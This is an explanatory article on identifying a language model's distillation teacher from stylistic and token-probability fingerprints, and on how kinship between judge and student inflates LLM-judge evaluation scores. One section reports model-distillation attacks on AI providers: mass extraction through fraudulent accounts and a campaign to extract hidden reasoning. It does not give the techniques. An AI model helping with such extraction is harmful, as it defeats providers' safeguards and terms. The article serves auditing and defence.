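# Tracing Model Lineage through Stylistic Fingerprints, and What Kinship Does to Evaluation Scores

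## How models become related, and where the relation enters an evaluation

Large language models learn to write by imitating text, and more and more of that text comes from other language models. Developers also use language models to grade one another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A grader may therefore be related to the model it grades. Auditors can sometimes trace this relation through stylistic habits that pass from one model to the next, and evaluators need to know how much it affects a score.

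For example, a developer might train two copies of the same small model, one on model A's answers to 30,000 prompts and the other on model B's answers to the same prompts. Both copies then answer 500 test questions. Model A, acting as judge, picks the copy trained on its own answers on 300 of the 500. Model B, judging the same pairs of answers, picks that copy on only 200, so which copy wins depends on which model is the judge.

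Those counts are imaginary, but Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in *Preference Leakage*, with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as A and B. The judges favoured their own students, as they did in most of the pairings the study tried.

### How one model descends from another

A developer first trains a network on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), which produces a base model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the training on prompts paired with written answers, adjusting the network's weights to make each token of the answer more probable. If another model wrote the answers, this is called distillation. In the notation of *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the developer sends prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to a teacher $T$, collects the responses $y_i = T(x_i)$,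 and fine-tunes a base model $S_0$ on the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ to produce the student $S$.

A student model is trained on its teacher's outputs, without receiving the teacher's weights. The outputs contain thousands of examples of how the teacher words a caveat or lays out a list, and the student learns these habits along with the facts because the training objective does not separate style from content.

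Two further kinds of training often follow. In preference optimisation the developer supplies pairs of answers with one marked as better, and training makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers, a rule or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, write the whole history as a chain:

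$$S^{(0)} \rightarrow S^{(1)} \rightarrow \cdots \rightarrow S^{(L)}$$

Distillation is the step from $S^{(0)}$ to $S^{(1)}$. An outside auditor may only ever see $S^{(L)}$.

Some of these histories are public. The makers of OLMo 2, an open model, fine-tuned it on GPT-4o responses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, took two mathematics models from Alibaba's Qwen line and trained them on answers from its own reasoning model, R1. Other groups then trained those two models further and released the results, and Jang and colleagues audited twelve of the resulting models. The weights of these twelve descend from Qwen and their training answers from R1, so they are related to both, and auditors have to specify which line of descent they are tracing.

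A model can also shape a student without writing any of its training text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek giving rubric-based grading tasks to Claude, Anthropic's model, which made Claude a source of reward for reinforcement learning. A student trained that way might learn Claude's preferences more than its writing style. A comparison of styles could miss the link, while a Claude judge might still favour the student. This mechanism is a guess, but it is a reason not to treat the lack of a stylistic match as proof that the models are independent.

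Li and colleagues distinguish three relations that can bias a judge. All three hold between the judge and the model that wrote the student's training data, not between the judge and the student directly:

- **Same model.** One model wrote the training data and also judges.
- **Inheritance.** A developer built one of the two from the other, either by fine-tuning its weights or by training a new model on its outputs. The judge can be the ancestor or the descendant.
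- **Same family.** Both come from one line, such as different sizes or versions of GPT. They share an architecture, and their pretraining data overlap heavily.

Below, "kinship" covers all three, as well as the simpler case of a judge scoring its own answers. The labels describe ancestry, not similarity. Two releases from one family may write very differently after separate fine-tuning, while a student model from another company may sound much like its teacher.

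### Six roles for a relative

The judge is the obvious place to look for a relative. There are five others.

| Role | What the model does | How kinship could move a score |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of training data | Supplies the answers the student imitates | The student acquires habits that a related judge rewards |
| Writer of test questions | Drafts the problems or prompts | The questions suit what that line of models does well |
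| Writer of reference answers | Supplies the text that counts as correct | A relative matches the reference in wording as well as substance |
| Writer of scoring criteria | Drafts the rubric | The rubric gives credit for the family's habits |
| Judge | Scores answers or picks a winner | The judge favours its own answers, or a relative's |
| Baseline model | Serves as the fixed opponent in pairwise tests | A judge related to the baseline marks every challenger down |

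One model often fills several of these roles at once. Li and colleagues found this overlap common around popular benchmarks, because developers use the strongest available model both to generate synthetic training data and to judge outputs, and for a long time that model was GPT-4. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a more recent case, which the company had blocked. The Chinese developer Zhipu used Claude to filter training data, write tasks with their solutions, and judge model outputs. An evaluator who didn't know this and chose Claude as an impartial judge of Zhipu's models would be giving it yet another role.

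### Inflation and deserved scores

Inflation is the part of a score that exists because of kinship, with the quality of the output held fixed. For judges, Li and colleagues express it as an inequality. Let $G$ be the model that wrote the training data, $J$ a judge related to $G$, and $J'$ an unrelated judge that is equally good at telling strong answers from weak ones. Let $y$ be the student's answer to prompt $x$, and $S_J(y \mid x)$ the score that $J$ gives it. Preference leakage, their name for this kind of inflation, occurs when

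$$\mathbb{E}[S_J(y \mid x)] > \mathbb{E}[S_{J'}(y \mid x)]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts and over the student's answers. The same idea extends to the other roles. Replace a reference answer that a relative wrote with an equally correct one from a stranger, and whatever the score loses was inflation.

A high score from a related judge is not necessarily inflated. Model A may be the better teacher, in which case its student would merit the higher score that judge A gives it.

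In the opening example, A's student wins 60% of comparisons under judge A and 40% under judge B. If its true merit is 50%, each judge is off by ten points. If its true merit is 60%, judge A is exactly right and the whole gap comes from judge B, which may favour its own student or may just be a poor judge. The two percentages are not enough to distinguish these possibilities, so evidence is needed from outside both families, such as human ratings or questions whose answers a program can check.

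The weak point of the inequality is the phrase "equally good". No evaluator has two judges that differ only in ancestry, so every real estimate of inflation depends on a stand-in for $J'$.

### Two kinds of evidence in text

If nobody has disclosed a model's history, an auditor has to infer it. One kind of evidence is probability. A language model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it. Multiply these along a text and the result is the text's likelihood under that model. The numbers get tiny, so researchers use the logarithm, the log-likelihood, usually averaged per token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the negative of that average, and lower perplexity means the text surprises the model less. Here are two models reading the four tokens "The answer is four" (with made-up probabilities):

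- Student: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 1/16; log-likelihood −2.77; perplexity 2.
- Stranger: 0.5 × 0.125 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 1/256; log-likelihood −5.55; perplexity 4.

A perplexity of 2 means that the student is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Some text is easy for every model to predict, so low perplexity on a sentence is not enough to show that whoever wrote it also taught the student. Rawat and colleagues found that raw likelihood can pick out the candidate with the most predictable prose instead of the true teacher. They correct for this with an earlier checkpoint of the student. Their method also needs token probabilities, which an auditor with only chat access does not have.

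The other kind of evidence is style. Stylometry uses writing habits to infer who wrote a text. Its best-known success was with the disputed *Federalist* papers, where the frequencies of small words such as "upon" pointed to James Madison over Alexander Hamilton. Small words are useful because writers hardly notice them and use them whatever the subject. For language models, several researchers replace the words with grammatical tags, so that "a careful answer" and "the red door" both become determiner-adjective-noun. Counting these part-of-speech patterns preserves information about sentence structure and discards most of the topic.

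A stylistic fingerprint differs from a watermark, which a provider plants deliberately, for example by nudging the model's choice of tokens according to a secret rule. Someone who knows the rule can test for the watermark and calculate how often the test would raise a false alarm. However, the provider must control the teacher and must have switched the watermark on before anyone collected the outputs. Later training can also weaken or remove it, as Rawat and colleagues point out. An auditor can look for an unplanted fingerprint after a suspicious model has appeared, but has no secret rule to test for and no built-in error rate. Two models may share a habit because one taught the other, or because both learned from a third model. To interpret a resemblance, the auditor therefore has to compare it with the resemblance among other plausible candidates.

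### Why lineage stays hidden

Most developers do not disclose their training data. Those who have distilled a competitor's model have an extra reason not to, since, as Jang and colleagues note, providers now forbid customers to use model outputs to train competing models. The dispute is over permission rather than the technique itself. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and widely used, and says that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones.

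In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That month OpenAI also accused DeepSeek, in a memo to Congress, of using disguised methods to copy American models, and Google reported a single campaign of over 100,000 requests against Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

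The numbers have grown since. By September, Anthropic had reported further campaigns by seven China-based labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. On September 30, OpenAI announced that it had stopped a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The company tied a core cluster of the activity to Moonshot but, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, published no technical evidence for the attribution.

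A joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026 names twelve models from four American developers as sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3. If that is even roughly right, a commercial model may have no single teacher. The list is not a reliable record of lineage, however. The advisory dates the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, yet the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Neither can have taught the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025. Perhaps the agencies had later revisions in mind.

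China's Ministry of Commerce replied on September 9 that the allegations lacked factual and legal grounds, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Beijing had already accused US AI firms in July of training their models on Chinese examples, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). Shen reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) that when US officials claimed Moonshot had distilled its Kimi K3 from an American model, researchers objected that nobody had shown evidence.

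The providers' disclosures give an auditor good reason to list a model as a candidate teacher, but they are weaker evidence that another model was trained on its outputs. Anthropic's February attributions rest on IP addresses, request metadata and similar records that outsiders cannot inspect, and the providers compete with the companies they accuse. Such logs are also more direct evidence that outputs were collected than that they were used in training. An auditor cannot tell from the number of exchanges what share of the final training data they make up, and Li and colleagues found that preference leakage grows with that share.

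Descent can also be accidental. According to Anthropic, SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors. Public datasets carry the same risk. UltraFeedback, a popular collection of prompts and responses, contains answers from many different models, so a developer who trains on it gives their model several teachers without querying any of them. Researchers struggle to find unrelated models for their experiments. Rawat and colleagues, who call model lineages "deeply entangled", looked for teachers and students from different American companies, reasoning that legal limits restrict distillation between those companies. They added Qwen models for breadth, but concede that earlier distillation is harder to rule out for those models.

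The name on a service may not identify the model that answers. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. An auditor who sampled those answers would have correctly matched their style to Claude but learned nothing about how the company's own model was trained. An evaluator would have credited the wrong model with the score. Where the weights are public, evaluators can avoid this problem by running the model on their own hardware. It is harder to tell which model underlies a product built on those weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

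### The order of work

The first step is to list which model fills each of the six roles, including roles that someone else filled before the evaluation began. The next is to trace lineage wherever the list has gaps, using documents first and then text or token probabilities. A verdict about lineage has its own error rate, so the auditor weighs the verdict before anyone acts on it. If a relation looks likely, the evaluator estimates how much it could inflate scores in that particular role. The evaluator then uses the estimate to choose the judges, references and baseline, and to decide which to keep apart. Statistical correction comes last, for the kinship that the design could not remove.

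## Identifying a teacher from text alone

An auditor with only chat access can collect the student's answers to a set of probe prompts and each candidate teacher's answers to the same prompts. The obvious method, picking the teacher whose answers most resemble the student's, works badly.

### Why plain resemblance fails

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) trained copies of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, as "students" on the outputs of five open "teacher" models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. ("B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.) The students learned to summarise, answer multiple-choice questions with reasoning, or follow general instructions. The researchers then tried three natural ways of matching students to teachers.

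Two methods compare the texts directly. Word overlap treats a text as a list of word counts and measures how closely two lists agree. BERTScore compares the numerical representations that a language model gives to words in context, so synonyms count as partial matches. On elementary science questions, the student of Llama 3 8B had a word overlap of 0.54 with its teacher and 0.56 with the 70B model. Classifiers that used only similarity scores reached an average AUC of about 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random true match above a random false one.

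The third way is to measure perplexity, since a student's text ought to be fairly predictable to the model that taught it. This didn't consistently identify the teacher on any of the tasks shown. Gemma, for example, assigned much higher perplexity to the film-review summaries that its own student wrote.

This is probably because two answers to the same question share most of their content words, whoever wrote them, and this overlap outweighs the differences in style. Perplexity also rises when a weak student writes something clumsy or wrong, as GPT-2 often does.

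A student model's writing can still be distinguished from its teacher's. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell three distilled models from their teachers. The classifiers were right 75%, 78% and almost 100% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor who expects a student to write exactly like its teacher will therefore miss real cases of distillation.

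Still, a student model does pick up some of its teacher's traits from the training data. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, once on responses from a Llama model and once on responses from a Gemma model. A classifier told the two resulting models apart with 98.9% accuracy. Both teachers had just been trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, yet the differences that remained between them were enough to distinguish their students. The classifier's task was easier than the auditor's, because it only had to separate two models, not match either one to its teacher.

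### A classifier on grammatical patterns

Wadhwa and colleagues had more success with part-of-speech patterns. They found the 50 most common sequences of four grammatical tags in the teachers' outputs and recorded which of them appeared in each text. They trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to identify the teacher from these patterns and applied it to the students' texts. For comparison, they trained one classifier using sequences of one to four words and another using BERT, an older language model that represents whole texts as vectors.

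| Dataset | Task | Part-of-speech patterns | Word sequences | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-DailyMail | News summaries | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| SumPubMed | Medical summaries | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | Film-review summaries | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| QuaRel | Physical relationships | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
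| Alpaca | General instructions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Random guessing among the five teachers would score 0.20. Grammar predicts the teacher better than word choice does on six of the seven datasets, though by only two or three points on the news and medical summaries.

These accuracies are for individual texts, but an auditor wants to know which teacher a model was trained on. If errors were spread randomly among the wrong teachers, a classifier with 55% accuracy would almost always identify the right one by a vote over 200 answers. But the vote can give the wrong result if the errors mostly point to the same teacher. The classifier also always outputs one of the candidates, even when the true teacher isn't among them.

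### SCOUT step by step

Jang and colleagues keep the grammatical patterns but drop the classifier. Their method, SCOUT, checks whether the student is closer to a candidate than other models usually are. The auditor sends probe prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ to the student $S$ and to each candidate $T_1, \dots, T_K$, and collects one response per prompt from each.

First, a program tags every word in the first 2,000 characters of a response and counts each run of three, four or five consecutive tags. Write $\phi(y)$ for the resulting list of counts for response $y$. Averaging a candidate's counts over all prompts gives its profile:

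$$\Phi(T_k) = \frac{\phi(T_k(x_1)) + \dots + \phi(T_k(x_N))}{N}$$

One response contains only the patterns that happened to come up, while a profile captures what the candidate does repeatedly.

Many patterns are just English, and every candidate uses them at about the same rate. To find these, SCOUT converts each profile to shares of its total. For each pattern $j$ it then takes the mean $\bar{p}_j$ and standard deviation $s_j$ of those shares across the candidates, and computes a contrast:

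$$c_j = \frac{s_j}{\bar{p}_j}$$

If four candidates use a pattern 10, 10, 11 and 9 times per thousand, its contrast is 0.07. A pattern that one candidate uses 8 times per thousand and the others never use has a contrast of 1.7. SCOUT discards the 15% of patterns with the lowest contrast.

It then measures how far a response from any model $M$ lies from each candidate's profile, using the filtered counts:

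$$\delta_i(M, T_k) = 1 - \cos\big(\phi(M(x_i)),\, \Phi(T_k)\big)$$

The cosine distance depends only on the proportions of the patterns, so doubling every count doesn't change it. A distance of 0 means the mixture of patterns is the same, and a distance of 1 means no patterns are shared.

These raw distances aren't comparable between candidates. A model with a middle-of-the-road style sits near everybody, and would look like everybody's teacher. SCOUT corrects for this by treating the other candidates as stand-ins for unrelated students. For each prompt it computes their average distance to $T_k$, and it computes one spread per candidate over all prompts:

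$$\mu_i(T_k) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq k} \delta_i(T_j, T_k), \qquad \sigma(T_k) = \operatorname{std}\{\delta_i(T_j, T_k) : j \neq k,\ 1 \le i \le N\}$$

The calibrated score subtracts the usual distance (centring) and divides by the spread (scaling):

$$Z(S, T_k) = \frac{1}{\sigma(T_k)} \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\delta_i(S, T_k) - \mu_i(T_k)\big]$$

The candidate with the lowest score, $\hat{T}$, is the provisional answer. SCOUT then checks its lead over the runner-up:

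$$G(S) = \min_{T' \neq \hat{T}} Z(S, T') - Z(S, \hat{T})$$

If $G(S)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the auditor accepts $\hat{T}$; otherwise, it abstains. The auditor sets $\tau$ using students whose teachers it already knows.

Here is an invented case with three candidates:

| Candidate | Student's distance | Usual distance | Spread | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
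| B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.05 | −1.6 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −1.0 |

The student is closest to A, at a distance of 0.30, but other models are typically 0.31 from A, so this is unremarkable. Its distance to B is 0.34, well below the usual 0.42. The student is also 0.10 closer to C than other models typically are, a bigger difference than for B, but distances to C vary twice as much, so this is weaker evidence. SCOUT selects B with a lead of 0.6. An auditor would accept B with a threshold of 0.5 but abstain with a threshold of 1.0.

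The patterns behind the scores are often recognisable. Llama 3.3 70B structures its mathematics answers with headings such as "## Step 2". Qwen-3-8B repeatedly writes "Let me", and GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, drops subjects and articles ("Need third"). Llama 3 70B wrote "I hope it is correct" in 140 of 200 responses. Students trained on outputs from GPT-OSS, Llama 3.3 and Qwen reproduced their teachers' habits on new prompts.

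### Results on released models

The harder of Jang and colleagues' two tests used the twelve public models that other groups had developed from DeepSeek's R1-trained Qwen models. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or self-play without any new R1 text, and the other two had been trained on R1 text again. The researchers audited each model against ten candidates, using 200 prompts from each of four datasets, two of mathematics problems and two of conversation.

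They ran the classifier of Wadhwa and colleagues on the same models, and also asked two language models, Mistral Medium 3.1 and Solar Pro 4, to name the teacher. For each prompt, they gave the language model one answer from each candidate under a shuffled letter, plus the suspect's answer, and told it to compare style and ignore content. They counted its most frequent choice over the 200 prompts as its final choice. The table shows how many of the twelve models each method assigned to R1.

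| Probe prompts | SCOUT | Pattern classifier | Mistral | Solar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 12 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| s1 (mathematics) | 12 | 9 | 11 | 12 |
| OASST1 (conversation) | 12 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dolly (conversation) | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Asking a good language model to identify the teacher works about as well as SCOUT on mathematics, but only SCOUT works on conversation, because it calibrates its distances. Without calibration, SCOUT would have used the same filtered patterns to name R1 for two of the twelve models on OASST1 and one on Dolly.

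The language models did better than chance on conversation. On Dolly, Mistral picked R1 for 28% of prompts, nearly three times the chance rate. But for eleven of the twelve suspects, it picked some other candidate at least as often as R1. It had no way to correct for a candidate that resembles every suspect.

The score of twelve out of twelve is limited evidence that SCOUT can identify a teacher, because all twelve models have the same teacher and descend from just two parents. A method that always answered "R1" would get the same score. SCOUT didn't assign either of the two original Qwen models to R1 on any of the four datasets, which is the main evidence that it doesn't always answer "R1", but these are only two negative cases. SCOUT also had to name a candidate for every released model, so this test doesn't measure whether it abstains when it should.

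### Results on students with known teachers

The other test fills that gap. Jang and colleagues trained small students, of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on about a thousand responses each from GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen-3-8B. They kept the students that improved, 19 trained on mathematics and 19 on conversation, and added Gemma 3 27B to the pool of candidate teachers as a decoy. They audited every student twice, once with its teacher in the pool and once without. They counted a detection only when the same candidate had a statistically significant lead on both of two probe sets. They set the thresholds using students built on other base models.

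| Method | Mathematics: detected | Mathematics: falsely accepted | Conversation: detected | Conversation: falsely accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Pattern classifier | 14 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 11 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| Mistral | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 | 12 of 19 | 3 of 19 |
| Solar | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 | 15 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

A false acceptance here means that the method named a candidate as the teacher after the researchers had removed the true teacher from the pool. The two language models did this in roughly a sixth to a third of such cases, even though they could answer "none". That makes them a poor basis for an accusation, however well they do when the pool is known to contain the teacher.

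SCOUT's zero false acceptances is the most important result in the table for anyone who plans to act on a verdict, but 19 trials can't establish that the true rate is zero. Even if the students were independent, a true rate of 15% would produce no false acceptances about one time in twenty. The threshold was also less accurate when Jang and colleagues fitted it without any students of the audited teacher. Correct decisions on individual mathematics audits fell from 74 of 76 to 58 of 76, although SCOUT still accepted no student whose teacher was missing.

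Response length, markup and sampling temperature do not explain the matches. Response length alone identified every student of GPT-OSS but none of Qwen's. With Markdown and mathematical markup removed, all 19 mathematics students were still closer to their teachers, relative to the rest of the pool, than before distillation. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, shifted the teacher's lead by about 0.014 on average, compared with a difference of 0.19 between teachers.

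The filter is a more serious worry. With 10% or 15% of the patterns removed, SCOUT named R1 for all twelve released models on OASST1. With no filter, or with 25% removed, it named R1 for only one. In the mathematics cohort, removing 25% produced 13 false acceptances out of 19 with one method of fitting the threshold and 19 out of 19 with the other. Jang and colleagues used 15% throughout and describe 10–15% as a stable region, but that range is narrow, and nobody knows whether it would be the same for a different pool. I would be wary of any verdict that changes between 10% and 15%.

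### How many prompts

SCOUT needs few prompts to identify a model's teacher. With five random prompts, it correctly attributed an average of 10.7 of the twelve released models on OpenMathInstruct and 11.7 on Dolly. It attributed all twelve correctly with 100 prompts on OpenMathInstruct and 50 on Dolly.

Jang and colleagues also derive a bound on the number needed. For each rival, take the true teacher's lead in calibrated score on each prompt. Let $\gamma$ be the smallest average lead over any rival, and $L$ the widest range of such a lead from prompt to prompt. A random sample of $B$ prompts gives the same answer as the full set with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

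$$B \ge \frac{L^2}{2\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{K-1}{\varepsilon}$$

With ten candidates, a 5% error allowance, $L = 4$ and $\gamma = 1$, this comes to 42 prompts. Halving the average lead roughly quadruples the number to 167, so a close rival takes many more prompts to rule out.

The bound assumes that the true teacher wins on the full set. More prompts remove noise but can't remove a bias like the one in the other methods. On Dolly, the pattern classifier and both language models ended up with one correct attribution in twelve, and collecting more answers did not help.

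### Persistence through later training

A fingerprint that vanished during reinforcement learning would be of little use to an auditor. Jang and colleagues followed thirteen public training sequences, including OLMo 2's, for which the developers had released checkpoints from successive stages. Five models served as the designated teachers. At each checkpoint $S^{(\ell)}$ the researchers computed the known teacher $T$'s average lead over the rest of the pool,

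$$G_T(S^{(\ell)}) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{T' \neq T}\big[Z(S^{(\ell)}, T') - Z(S^{(\ell)}, T)\big]$$

and subtracted the value from before distillation. The result was positive in all 68 measurements after distillation, 42 of them from checkpoints that had undergone further training, mostly preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

All twelve R1 descendants also remained closer to R1 than the original Qwen model had been. Seven of them had a larger lead than their immediate parent on OpenMathInstruct, but only three did on s1, so later training doesn't reliably strengthen or weaken the fingerprint.

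A teacher's fingerprint may survive reinforcement learning because the model trains on its own answers, which already have the teacher's style, and a reward for correct mathematics does little to change that style. Fine-tuning on a different teacher's answers, however, can quickly replace the fingerprint.

The fingerprint also appears in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Its training data included responses from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training moved its style towards both, and both leads remained positive in four models that other groups developed from it.

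This measurement is easier than an audit, because the researchers knew which teacher to look for. A positive change means that the student moved towards that teacher relative to the pool, but an auditor without that knowledge might still have named the wrong one.

### Learning a style from many examples

SCOUT builds its profiles from a few hundred responses. An auditor with more text and computing power can train a model on each candidate family's writing. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, did this for GPT, Claude and Gemini, using about 30,000 texts per family. Their method, ATLAS, fits a small set of extra weights for each family to an open model, Qwen2.5-7B. It then measures how much each set improves on the unmodified model's prediction of a suspect's text. Like SCOUT, ATLAS calibrates its results, standardising each improvement against what the same weights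 achieve on texts from unrelated models. The auditor's own model computes the likelihoods, so the method needs no token probabilities from the suspect.

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on six public student models whose makers had named the teacher. It matched between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to the right family. It rejected a text when none of the three families' weights improved on the unmodified model. It rejected 1% to 30% of the students' texts, versus 68% and 75% for two comparison models with no reported distillation from these families.

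ATLAS was then run on recent commercial and open-weight models with no confirmed teacher. Kimi K2.6 resembled Claude in 85% of its texts, MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo resembled Claude in 94%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembled GPT in 91%. The rejection rates were almost zero.

Ko and colleagues rightly call these resemblances, which don't establish who a model's teachers were. ATLAS could match models to only three families, and Grok 4.7 came out as 92% GPT. The low rejection rates aren't strong evidence of distillation either. The two models with high rates are small ones from late 2024, so the difference may partly reflect how all large models write in 2026. A fairer comparison would use a recent, capable model that was demonstrably not trained on output from any of the three families, but such a model may be hard to find.

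### Choosing the probe prompts

A prompt is useful for identifying a model's teacher if it leaves the model free to write in its own way. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier to tell eight model families apart. It was right on 95% of answers that argued a case or gave advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations, but only 39% of answers that combined several sources and 36% of rewrites of a given text. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The classifier identified the models themselves, not their teachers, but a task that hides a model's own style presumably also hides one inherited from a teacher.

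The student and the candidate teachers should also answer in the same language. A classifier that Modarres and colleagues trained on grammatical and vocabulary features in English scored 17% on Chinese answers and 15% on Persian, barely above chance.

The auditor also wants the text as the model produced it. Paraphrasing every answer cut the accuracy of Modarres and colleagues' combined features from 81% to 72%, and removing formatting, punctuation and capitals from the paraphrases lowered it to 56%. Answers that have been edited or passed through someone else's product may therefore have lost much of the evidence. An auditor also shouldn't compare a student's visible reasoning with a candidate's polished final answer. Models often write "Let me try" when they reason, so a match on that phrase may only show that both texts contain reasoning.

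Prompts from the student's own training data can mislead, because the student may be reciting the teacher's answers. One R1-trained model, s1.1-32B, had trained on every s1 probe prompt together with R1's answer, so Jang and colleagues excluded it from tests with that set.

For most audits, two sets of about 200 prompts from different domains seem a sensible minimum, with a candidate accepted only if both sets yield the same one. Jang and colleagues used that rule in their controlled test, and it prevented false acceptances that a single set would have allowed.

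### Choosing the candidate pool

Jang and colleagues concede that there is no accepted way to assemble a pool of candidates. The choice affects both which models can be named and how unusually close a student appears to each one, because SCOUT calculates each candidate's usual distance using the other candidates. Adding a model that writes very much like candidate B lowers B's usual distance, so the same student's closeness to B looks less unusual.

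The pool needs every plausible teacher, including any suggested by providers' disclosures or the developer's own papers. It also needs several unlikely teachers as a baseline for ordinary distance. Close relatives of the true teacher can make the method fail even when the pool includes the teacher. If the auditor has an earlier checkpoint and token probabilities, the method of Rawat and colleagues works better on such relatives.

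Attribution can be less accurate when the model version changes, even within the same family. Ko and colleagues trained ATLAS on one version of each of five families and then tested it on other versions. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 84.3%, and ATLAS attributed about a third of the Gemini texts to Claude. An auditor should therefore collect text from the version that was available when the suspected distillation took place, but that version may since have been withdrawn. By the time Jang and colleagues gathered their conversation data, the service they used no longer offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they substituted Claude Sonnet 4. Auditors can reduce this problem by saving responses from commercial models before the providers withdraw them.

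Before trusting a verdict, the auditor can test the method on known cases, using the same prompts and pool of candidate teachers. For a student with a documented teacher, the method should identify that teacher. If the suspect's base model is public, the method should not attribute it to the suspected teacher. If it does, the resemblance existed before any distillation and can't count as evidence of it.

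## Identifying a teacher from token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint

When a student model's weights are public, an auditor can feed it any text and read the probability it assigns to each token. Training on a teacher's answers makes text in that teacher's style more probable under the student. A natural test is therefore to collect new answers from each candidate teacher, score them under the student, and pick the candidate whose answers have the highest average likelihood.

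Identifying a teacher from token probabilities and an earlier checkpoint did worse than random guessing when Rawat and colleagues tested it. They tried the method on 19 student models whose teachers they knew, with four candidate teachers for each. It identified the right teacher for two students, while random guessing would average almost five.

### Why raw likelihood misleads

Raw likelihood favors predictable prose, whichever model wrote it. Training a student on GPT-OSS-120B's terse notes raises the probability it assigns to them, but it may still assign a higher probability to the numbered steps of a candidate that had no part in its training. Raw likelihood failed to identify the teacher for all twelve students of GPT-OSS and Qwen-3-8B, and for five of the seven students of Llama 3.3 70B.

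Reversing the comparison by scoring the student's answers under each candidate teacher raised the total only to nine of 19. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the reversed comparison for models that handle images as well as text. It warns that a teacher's high confidence may only mean that the sample is easy for most models.

### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

DistillDetect, Rawat and colleagues' method, measures how much more predictable each candidate's text became while the student was training. It scores the same text under the student $S$ and under an earlier checkpoint $R$, ideally from just before the distillation. Let $y_i^{(k)}$ be candidate $T_k$'s answer to prompt $x_i$. Let $\ell_M(x, y)$ be the negative log-probability that model $M$ gives to $y$ after $x$, averaged over tokens, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The score is

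$$f(T_k(x_i), S) = \ell_R(x_i, y_i^{(k)}) - \ell_S(x_i, y_i^{(k)})$$

Easy text has a low $\ell$ under both models, so its easiness cancels out. Here is an invented case:

| Candidate | Earlier checkpoint, $\ell_R$ | Student, $\ell_S$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.04 |
| B | 1.45 | 1.05 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Raw likelihood would point to A, because the student predicts A's answers best, but the earlier checkpoint predicted them almost as well. B's answers improved by 0.40, so the student gives their tokens about 1.5 times the probability that the checkpoint did. C's score is also positive, which could happen if training had simply made the student better at mathematics. The auditor therefore needs to know how far one candidate leads the others, because a positive score is not evidence of distillation.

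Only the student and the checkpoint have to supply token probabilities. The candidates supply ordinary text, so the pool can include closed commercial models.

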